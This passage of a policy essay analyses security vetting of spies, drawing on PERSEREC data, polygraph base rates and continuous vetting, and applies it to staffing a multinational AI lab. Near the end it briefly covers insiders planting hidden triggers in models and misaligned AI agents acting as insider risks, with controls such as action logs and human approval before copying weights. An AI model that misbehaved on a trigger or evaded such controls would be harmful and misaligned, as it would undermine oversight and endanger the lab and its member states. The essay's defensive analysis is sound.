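Voters can also return the old government to power, and it would inherit the files. So how much allies can safely share depends partly on how long the information stays sensitive. Norway could tell Magyar's government where a Russian submarine will be next week, because that will hardly matter by the next election. But details that could identify the source in Murmansk will endanger him for as long as he lives.

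## How far can vetting lower the chance of a spy?

Once allies trust Hungary's government again, they will go back to relying on its vetting of individual officers. Nobody can directly measure how much such vetting helps, because nobody knows how many spies it keeps out or how many get through. The closest substitute is research on spies who were caught.

### Americans who spied

PERSEREC, a US defence department research centre, has collected such cases since the 1980s. It was founded after John Walker, a navy radioman, turned out to have spied for 20 years. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Courts convicted most of them, but the study also includes some who defected or died before trial.

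Herbig classes 186 of the cases as classic espionage, which mostly means passing secrets to a foreign government. In 134 of these, or 72%, the person held a clearance when the spying began. Another 10 used a former clearance, and 20 relied on an accomplice's access.

Governments give secrets mainly to people with clearances, so most spies will have one, and the 72% figure is not the failure rate of vetting. But the first check usually came too early to find any spying, as in most of the European cases since 2014, and many weaknesses probably developed later. Half of those who began spying after 1989 were at least 40 years old.

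Herbig also identified each person's only or main motive:

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 | 47 | 25 |
| Loyalty to another country or cause | 15 | 13 | 24 |
| Resentment, usually about work | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Wish to please someone | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| Coercion | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Thrills or recognition | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 68 | 74 | 67 |

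Money troubles are the easiest of these for an investigator to see. Of the 209 spies, 68 reportedly had trouble with debt in the six months before they started spying. In the same period, 20 had marital problems and 20 had begun an affair. While they were spying, 44 showed unexplained wealth. The true numbers are probably higher, because Herbig worked mainly from press reports, books and court papers, which often leave out such details.

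These figures are hard to use without knowing how many loyal officials have the same problems. Suppose one spy in three has trouble with debt, as in Herbig's sample, and one loyal official in ten does too (an invented figure). If one official in 10,000 is a spy, learning about Eva's €40,000 debt would raise the chance that she is one to about 1 in 3,000. The debt might justify a conversation about her finances, but it is very weak evidence of espionage.

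Coercion was nobody's main motive for spying after 1979, although several of NATO's vetting criteria concern people who could be pressured. Vetting may have kept such people away from secrets, or recruiters may have found willing spies more useful.

European cases suggest that pressure still matters. The Swedish Defence Research Agency studied 70 people convicted of spying in 20 European countries between 2008 and 2024. Science Norway's *How spies are recruited in Europe* reports that some were recruited through threats, though more than half received money. But the researchers found no case in which a recruiter used alcohol or drug abuse for blackmail, according to Nordic Defence Sector. Heavy drinking may still be a good reason to refuse a clearance, because a drunk official can be careless with secrets.

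Both studies cover only known spies, which can distort even encouraging results. Herbig found that 37% of the earliest group spied for five years or more, compared with 18% of those who began after 1989. Spies may be getting caught sooner, but the data leave out anyone who started in 2005 and was still undetected in 2015, and including such people would raise the recent figure. Marta Velazquez, whom Cuba recruited in 1983, was not publicly known as a suspected spy until 2013, too late for PERSEREC's previous study in 2008.

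### Eight spies and 1,598 loyal employees

Even when a check flags most spies, most of the people it flags may be innocent. The clearest example is the polygraph, or lie detector, which records changes in heart rate and other bodily responses while a person answers questions. The US energy department used it to screen staff at its laboratories. In the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a committee of scientists calculated what would happen if 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, took the test.

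| Setting of the test | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Spies who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 |

At the sensitive setting, 1,606 people fail, and about one in 200 of them is a spy, compared with one in 1,000 among all employees. The result is therefore informative, but the employer has to investigate 1,598 loyal people to find eight spies. The strict setting avoids most of this work, but eight of the ten spies pass.

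The real results would probably be worse. The committee assumed a more accurate test than the research supported and a high rate of spies, one per 1,000 employees. At one per 10,000, about 2,000 people would fail the sensitive test for every spy it caught.

When almost everyone is loyal, a check that wrongly flags even a small share of loyal people produces far more false alarms than there are spies to find. This base-rate problem applies equally to searches for debts, foreign contacts or suspicious downloads.

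A second check can reduce false alarms. Suppose investigators look into all 1,606 people who failed, and that they clear 95% of the loyal ones and recognise 80% of the spies (both rates are invented). They would be left with about six spies and 80 loyal employees. But this works only if the second check looks at something different from the first, because a spy whose handlers have prepared him for one interview may do well in the next.

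Past cases show both the value and the limits of the polygraph. Jim Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, failed a routine test in 1995. The result led investigators to examine his travel and finances, and he was arrested the following year. But Cuba gave Velazquez and her fellow agent Ana Montes practice polygraph tests, and Montes later became the top Cuba analyst at the Pentagon's intelligence agency.

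The National Research Council thought polygraphs might deter some spies and prompt confessions, partly because people believe they work. It recommended that employers treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate, never to dismiss. It also warned that officials who trusted polygraphs too much might neglect other precautions. The energy department later cut its screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

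### Whom to check more carefully

An employer that can't examine everyone closely has to decide where better vetting would help most. In this invented example, an international organisation employs 2,000 people. Each of 1,900 employees has a one in 10,000 chance of being a spy. For the other 100, the chance is one in 200, perhaps because they come from a country whose vetting office is careless and a hostile service has noticed.

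The expected number of spies is 1,900 ÷ 10,000 plus 100 ÷ 200, or 0.19 + 0.50 = 0.69. If each person's chance of being a spy is independent of everyone else's, the chance that there are none is about e^(−0.69), or 50%, so the chance of at least one is also about 50%.

| Change | Expected spies | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 50% |
| Halve the rate among the 1,900 | 0.595 | 45% |
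| Halve the rate among the 100 | 0.44 | 36% |
| Let only a tenth of each group see the secret | 0.069 | 7% |

Halving the rate in the small group helps more, and it takes 100 better investigations instead of 1,900. Each of those investigations removes 50 times as much risk. But 199 of every 200 people in that group are loyal, so belonging to it is a reason to investigate someone more closely, not to refuse them.

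Concentrating vetting on the small group also has a limit. Even if the organisation removed every spy from that group, there would still be a 17% chance of at least one spy among the other 1,900 employees. A hostile service that learned who received the extra checks could target everyone else instead.

In the last row of the table, fewer people see the document, as with Norway's submarine report. This lowers the risk to the document far more than halving either rate would, and it doesn't involve vetting.

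The assumption of independence often fails, because spies recruit people they know. Herbig found that of 27 Americans recruited after 1989, 11 had been recruited by friends or relatives. In the Swedish study, a third of the convicted people had worked with others, such as partners or colleagues. If all the spies in the example came in pairs, the expected number would still be 0.69, but the chance of having any would fall to about 29%. However, each spy would have an accomplice, and the two could cover for each other.

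A corrupt vetting official would cause a similar problem. Someone in Herman Simm's position could help several agents pass vetting, so one failure would affect many clearances. Checking each applicant more thoroughly would do little good if the same official could ignore the results.

### Continuous vetting

Since most of the spies in Herbig's study began spying after they were cleared, later checks could matter more than the first one. If a serious debt is equally likely to arise at any point in a ten-year NATO SECRET clearance, then unless someone reports it, it will go unnoticed for an average of five years. With a seven-year clearance, the average is three and a half years.

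The United States has largely replaced such periodic reviews with continuous vetting. Computers regularly search criminal, terrorism and financial databases as well as public records. When a search raises an alert, officials decide whether it is valid and worth investigating, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and Continuous Vetting*. They may then help the person deal with the problem, or suspend or revoke the clearance.

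The US government has already enrolled its national security staff in continuous vetting. Defence contractors now complete a questionnaire every five years instead of undergoing a periodic reinvestigation, according to *DCSA Revises Continuous Vetting Requirements for Defense Contractors* (Smith, 2026). Across the government, requests for reinvestigations fell from 7,716 in the first quarter of 2025 to 100 in the same quarter of 2026, according to the job site article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS*.

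The same article reports about 1.13 new, usable alerts per 100 enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, the imaginary organisation with 2,000 employees would receive about 90 alerts a year, but it would expect less than one spy. Most alerts would therefore have nothing to do with espionage. They could still be useful, since a manager would want to know if someone with access to secrets had been arrested for fraud.

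But an alert helps only if someone deals with it. Official figures in the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* show that the number of alert cases awaiting resolution rose from about 9,000 to 27,000 in the second quarter of 2026. This contributed to the total backlog of investigations, which had grown from 98,000 in January to 152,000.

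The delays also affect people who have done nothing wrong. Executive Gov reported in September 2026 that unresolved alerts had kept some contractors' employees from moving to new posts. The agency responsible for most of the checks said it had trouble contacting some of the people concerned. In July the US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, was still urging the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to act on its vetting recommendations (Jamison (2026), in *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges*).

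No public evidence yet shows whether continuous vetting catches more spies than periodic review. It should be better at finding new debts and arrests, but it is probably worse at finding things that no database contains, such as a secret affair or a growing admiration for a foreign government. A periodic reinvestigation gave someone a reason to interview the official and perhaps a few colleagues. Under continuous vetting, an official who triggers no alerts may go many years without such an interview.

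Colleagues could fill this gap, but they often don't report what they notice. In a 1994 American poll that Herbig cites, about half of respondents said they would immediately report a co-worker who broke security rules, while the rest said they would first try to persuade the person to stop. In later focus groups, people said they would report behaviour clearly connected to security, such as keeping secret papers at home, but were more reluctant to report drinking or marital problems.

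Continuous vetting would also be harder for an international employer. If Eva borrowed money from a Belgian bank, a search of Czech databases might not find the loan. Czech authorities would need regular access to records in every country where Czech citizens worked, and privacy law might forbid that.

### People with families abroad

Vetting is more likely to raise a false alarm about an applicant with parents in Russia or China, because that applicant has more foreign contacts to explain and more records that investigators can't obtain.

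NATO's concern about relatives abroad has some basis. Of the 67 Americans in Herbig's most recent group, 24 acted mainly out of loyalty to another country or cause, nearly as many as acted mainly for money. The Norwegian intelligence researcher Tom Røseth says Russia has forced people in Ukraine to cooperate because they had family ties to Russia.

But people without foreign family can have divided loyalties too. Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst from a wealthy American family, spied for Cuba for about 30 years because he admired its revolution. PERSEREC's 2008 study found that 65% of American spies were born in the United States, according to Secrecy News. Foreign-born people were still overrepresented among the spies relative to their share of the population. This may be partly because of where investigators looked, and because more people were prosecuted for crimes such as breaking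 export controls.

Even a real difference in risk can be a poor reason to refuse people. Suppose that having close relatives in a hostile country makes someone four times as likely to spy, raising the rate from one in 10,000 to one in 2,500. If an authority refused all such applicants, it would turn away 2,499 loyal people for every spy. Many of them would have language skills and knowledge of foreign countries that an intelligence service badly needs.

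*Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) argues that measures against spying should do more good than harm. On these invented figures, a blanket refusal would be justified only if one spy did more harm than the loss of 2,499 loyal employees. That could be true for a few posts, but for most it would make more sense to ask whether the relatives are actually vulnerable and to limit what the person sees.

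Some methods also produce false alarms for reasons unrelated to risk. The National Research Council found evidence that truthful members of stigmatised groups may react to a polygraph in ways that look like lying. Truthful people who know the examiner already suspects them could react the same way. An applicant whose relatives have drawn suspicion all his life might be nervous for either reason. The Spanish naval officer who lost his clearance after beginning a relationship with a woman born in the Soviet Union may have been another false alarm.

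Critics of vetting sometimes point to higher refusal rates for people with foreign ties. If an authority refuses 12% of applicants with close relatives abroad and 3% of the others, the cause could be prejudice, but the first group might also have more missing records or apply for more sensitive posts. Equal rates wouldn't prove fairness either, because one group might have fewer problems but face a stricter standard.

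A better test of bias would be to give officials files that were identical except for the relatives' country. Researchers could also compare how often people broke security rules after they were cleared. If those with foreign relatives did so less often than their colleagues, the authority had probably held them to a stricter standard.

Testing whether the refusals were accurate is much harder. The rejected applicants never received the secrets, so nobody can find out which of them would have given those secrets away.

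## What would national vetting give a multinational AI lab?

Seven European governments may soon have to decide whom to trust in a shared AI lab. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. The French presidency's press release *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research lab starting with more than €1 billion. The lab should begin work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

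All seven states belong to NATO, so each already has investigators who vet people for access to the alliance's secrets. They could also vet their own citizens for the lab, and the lab could accept the results. How much this would matter depends on what the lab keeps secret. Its founders want it to practise open science, and spies don't need to steal research that the lab publishes. Governments also plan to give it 100 million hours of AI chip time a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously, which is modest compared with earlier proposals.

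### Plans for a larger lab

In 2024, the International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* proposed a European lab with about 3,000 staff and 400,000 advanced chips, modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. Most of the lab's research would have been open, with only basic security. An upper tier with much stricter security would have covered the most capable models and sensitive work such as automated cyber defence.

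*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into a detailed plan. The founding members would be European states and trusted partners such as Canada. Upper-tier teams would work in-house, and partner institutions across Europe would do much of the rest, with access depending on trust and security clearance. The lab's leadership would include a Director of Security. A member state that passed on technology without permission could lose its voting rights, access to sensitive work or membership, a penalty that NATO lacks.

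The blueprint delays "wide security clearances" and increased vetting until AI capabilities cross thresholds that the members have set in advance. This would spare most early recruits an intrusive check. But investigations take months, and anyone who then failed one would already know how the lab built its models. Vetting the upper tier from the start would be safer.

The most detailed recent plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The plan models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation set up to run communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than CERN or the Manhattan Project because AGI will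 probably have mainly commercial uses.

The suggested founders are the five members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, plus Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. The project would hire one or more AI companies to do the development. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding states. If the technology allows, the founders would encrypt the model weights and each hold a part, and nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine) agreed.

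Forethought concedes that involving more countries could make security harder, but it offers no rule for clearing staff. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Vetting is not on the list of major decisions that need wider support, so the United States could apparently write the vetting rules itself.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thinks the lack of a detailed plan is the biggest obstacle to a "CERN for AI" (Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*). Staff vetting is one of the details founders would have to settle.

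### How stealing weights differs from stealing papers

Rainer Rupp copied NATO papers for East Germany for 12 years, but an insider at an AI lab might need to copy only one set of files, the model's weights. RAND, an American research organisation, warned in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* that anyone who stole them would have the lab's "crown jewels" and could abuse them almost without restraint.

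The size of model weights does little to protect them from theft. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* points out that weights can fill terabytes and still be trivial to copy over a connection with no speed limit. At one gigabyte per second, for example, copying a two-terabyte model would take about 33 minutes.

NATO can repair some of the damage from a leak by changing its codes or redrawing a plan, but a lab can't take back stolen weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), written about an American project, therefore recommends planning for crisis diplomacy with whoever holds the stolen copy.

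Model weights become outdated, as NATO's papers do, so a stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear. The thief also needs enough chips to run it. But a model that can help someone break into a power company's computers can still do so after the lab releases a successor, and it becomes less dangerous only as defences improve.

Weights are in one respect easier to protect than NATO's plans, because most of a lab's researchers can use a model without being able to copy it, whereas NATO has to give its plans to the commanders who will carry them out. The lab can keep the weights on a few guarded servers. Research ideas are harder to contain. A later RAND report explains that they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, and that someone can pick them up from a colleague's screen. Limits on copying can't stop a researcher who remembers how the lab trained its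 best model from taking that knowledge to Beijing or California, so vetting may do more to protect the lab's ideas than its weights.

An insider could change a model instead of stealing it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how insiders could corrupt training data or plant a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. It also cites a report that an intern sabotaged a model's training by altering code, though few details are known. If several governments relied on the same model, one saboteur could harm all of them.

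### Insiders at today's AI companies

RAND's 2024 study identified 38 distinct ways to attack a lab's weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*; Irregular is a security company whose chief executive was a co-author. The study also defined five security levels. The International Center for Future Generations summarised them, with rough figures for the attackers' resources:

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Their resources |
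|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups or insiders | $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state-level hackers on routine operations | $10 million |
| SL5 | The best such hackers on their top priorities | $1 billion |

The 2024 European proposal set its upper tier at SL3 to SL4, which would protect against an angry employee acting alone but might not protect against one backed by a foreign intelligence service. A lab with one of the world's best models could well become a top priority for such a service.

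RAND advised AI companies to begin by reducing the number of people with access to the weights, setting up insider-threat programmes, and hiring outsiders to simulate attacks. Companies have since adopted some technical defences. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a typical frontier company as limiting how fast data can leave its network, requiring several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, and monitoring for unusual activity.

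These defences have limits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that at least two leading AI companies have had research stolen, and that many more cases are likely not public. In one case that the TrojAI report cites, the US Department of Justice charged a Google employee with taking AI trade secrets to start his own company in China. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that leading developers admit they can't yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a state's intelligence service.

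Most technology companies rely on commercial background checks. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) considers these inadequate against states that recruit insiders or get people hired for remote jobs under false pretences. As remedies, it discusses having governments extend formal clearances to AI researchers in sensitive posts, or run only the most relevant checks, such as a search for links to foreign intelligence, without issuing a clearance.

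National vetting would help a joint lab most by checking staff against security service files, which a company can't search itself. Clearances would also let some of the lab's staff read secret warnings about groups trying to steal from it. A list of hostile recruiters might be more useful to the lab's security team than another background check.

### Three ways to vet the staff

The lab could copy NATO and let each state clear its own citizens. It could instead leave every clearance to the host state, or set up a joint office that reads the national files and can refuse an applicant.

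| | Each state clears its own | The host clears everyone | A joint office decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the evidence | The home state | The host, which may ask other states for records | The home state and the joint office |
| Who can withdraw a clearance | The home state | The host | The joint office |
| Where an applicant could contest a refusal | The home state's courts, if its law allows | The host's courts, if its law allows | A tribunal created by treaty |
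| Where a suspected thief would normally stand trial | The host state or the home state | The host state | The host state, unless the treaty provides otherwise |
| Main cost in recruits | Citizens of non-members may have nobody to clear them | Some foreigners won't open their lives to the host's security service | A second review means a longer wait |
| Main cost in sovereignty | Each state must live with the others' mistakes | The others lose control over who works there | States must show one another their files |

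Slow vetting could lose the lab recruits, because good AI researchers have other offers. The 2024 proposal allowed an average of €500,000 a year for each member of staff. Someone who can earn that much may not wait eight months for a clearance when a London company wants her to start next week. The lab could let her begin on open research, but she might then spend those months away from the project she was hired for.

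The host-state design leaves it unclear which country is the host if the lab is spread over several, as in Forethought's plan. An engineer in Toronto might work on a model in Arizona that has a backup in Rotterdam. Canada, the United States and the Netherlands could each claim to be the host, and if she stole the weights, all three might want to prosecute her. Members would have to settle this in the treaty, since NATO's rules on which state has the first right to prosecute were written for soldiers and don't fit civilian engineers.

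A joint office could ask for more than the bare assurance that the EU Council receives without needing the whole file. For example, it could ask about the applicant's debts, foreign contacts and any doubts the investigators had. Some states would still refuse, or leave out whatever might embarrass them.

### How each design would handle three insiders

Imagine a lab in the Netherlands with ten member states. The head of one member's vetting office secretly works for Russia, as Herman Simm did in Estonia, and wants to place an engineer called Karl in the lab. Under the NATO design, the official only has to clear Karl, and the lab receives a certificate that looks like any other.

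If the Dutch handled everyone's clearance, the official could still hide what his own country's records showed about Karl. But Dutch investigators would interview Karl themselves and might ask about money he couldn't explain. A joint office could also ask for original records and call a former employer. Over time, it might notice that one country never reported doubts about anyone.

But a spy inside the joint office could learn the secrets of applicants from all ten countries, so the office would need to limit each reviewer to a few files and have reviewers from two different states approve each applicant.

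The second insider is Nora, a Canadian engineer who joins with no intention of spying and passes every check. Two years later her brother is in serious debt, and a foreign intelligence service offers to pay it off in return for her help. None of the designs could have detected this when she applied. They differ in what happens after a colleague reports that she keeps asking for access she doesn't need.

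With national clearances, the lab would send the report to Ottawa, where officials would have to judge someone who had spent two years abroad. The Dutch could act faster because they could examine her local bank account and have her followed, but they might know nothing about her brother. A joint office could compare the lab's logs with what both governments knew. It would probably work best of the three, as long as both governments answered its questions within days.

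The hardest case is an engineer who steals on his own government's orders. Suppose Denmark's government fears that the larger members will one day cut it off from the lab's models, so it orders Anders, a Danish engineer at the lab, to bring home a copy. He has no debts or secret lover for vetting to uncover, and he isn't betraying his country. Danish vetting would find him loyal to Denmark, but that loyalty would lead him to follow the order. If the lab complained, the Danish government could confirm his clearance.

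The Dutch could refuse to clear Anders, but they would have no evidence against him. A joint office could bar Danish officials from his case and still find nothing. If the order had come from the Dutch government to a Dutch engineer, the host-state design would be the worst of the three, because one government would control the checks, the police and the courts. Forethought has a similar worry about the strongest member, the United States. Its plan splits the encrypted weights and gives every founder's leaders a switch that can shut down the data centres, so that the United States can't simply take them over.

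The members could deter such orders by agreeing on penalties for governments that give them, as Petropoulos and colleagues propose. They should also decide in advance what each member is entitled to receive. If the treaty gives Denmark a copy of every model, Anders would only be delivering what Denmark already has a right to.

On balance, a joint office handles the first two insiders best, but it is slow, intrusive and hard to negotiate. A lab could use it only for the few dozen people who can access the weights or change how a model is trained, and accept national clearances for everyone else.

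### Limits on what a cleared person can do

None of the designs would reliably stop Anders, so the lab would also need controls that work on people it has no reason to suspect. The first is to give very few people access to the weights. This can reduce the risk more than better vetting does, as in the earlier calculation for an organisation with 2,000 employees.

Requiring two people to approve any copy of the weights reduces the risk of theft further. Suppose 20 engineers can copy the weights, and each has a one in 200 chance of being a spy, a deliberately high figure for people whom foreign services would target. The chance that at least one is a spy is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%. If a theft needs two spies, the chance that there are enough of them is about 0.45%.

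That figure depends on the spies being unconnected and on honest colleagues reading what they approve. A government could place two of its citizens in the group, so the approvals should come from people of different nationalities. Anders would then have to recruit or deceive, say, a Japanese colleague. Applying the same rule to changes in the training code would make sabotage harder.

Limits on copying give the lab time to react. If data can leave the servers at no more than one megabyte per second, the two-terabyte model takes 23 days to copy instead of 33 minutes, and after an hour the thief has less than 0.2% of it. The delay helps only if someone notices the theft, so the lab should log every attempt to reach the weights and store the logs where the engineers being logged can't alter them, perhaps with a second copy in another member state. It would also have to control who enters the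 server rooms, since a thief who walks out with a disk doesn't need the network.

A small counterintelligence unit could follow up the alerts and keep in touch with the members' security services. People should also be able to go to it for help. If Nora could report the offer to pay her brother's debts without losing her job, she might do so before accepting it. The unit's staff should come from several countries, so that no government can quietly suppress a case about its own citizen.

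Finally, the members would need to agree on a rule for immediate suspension. The lab's director could cut off anyone's access within minutes, while keeping them on full pay and without accusing them of anything. The person's home state would learn of the suspension at the same time but could not reverse it. A panel that excluded that state would either restore access or extend the suspension within, say, two weeks. Directors could abuse this power to get rid of a difficult colleague or to please a large member state, so the review should come quickly.

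The lab could make a suspension less obvious to a suspected spy by having everyone's access to the weights expire each week unless a manager renews it. An engineer whose renewal was late would not know whether he was under suspicion or his manager was away.

These controls would also apply to AI agents, which no state can vet as insiders. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) argues that AI models working in government agencies can pose the same risks as human staff, and that existing insider-risk policies have not adapted. The same is probably true of a lab that uses AI agents in its research. An agent has no nationality, bank account or former employer to check, but the lab can log the agent's actions and require human approval before it copies anything.

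### What if the members are rivals?

NATO's members accept one another's clearances partly because they want to keep their secrets from the same outsiders. A lab that included both the United States and China would lack that shared purpose. The Americans might trust an engineer less if he held a Chinese clearance, because it would mean that Beijing trusted him. On this view, NATO is a poor model for any lab whose members compete with one another.

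The objection is right about clearances. But NATO allies have also distrusted each other, and they handled Portugal in 1974 and Hungary more recently by limiting what those governments saw rather than by vetting their officials more thoroughly. Rivals could do the same more openly, by leaving clearances out of their agreement and deciding only who may have access to what.

Both of the larger proposals would already give some members less access than others. Petropoulos and colleagues would confine partial members to less sensitive work. Forethought would encourage China to join as a non-founding member. China could then buy a share of the project and vote, but would not hold any part of the encrypted weights. China would probably not accept, because it would have to stop training its most advanced models outside the project while the United States held a majority of the votes.

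A rival that joined on such terms would want proof that the lab was not building something to use against it. Brundage thinks sceptical outsiders need to be able to verify that an AI system is safe without weakening its security, a problem familiar from arms control. For instance, Chinese inspectors could question a model on the lab's own machines and take away only their notes. The Americans wouldn't have to trust the inspectors, as long as they had no way to copy the model.
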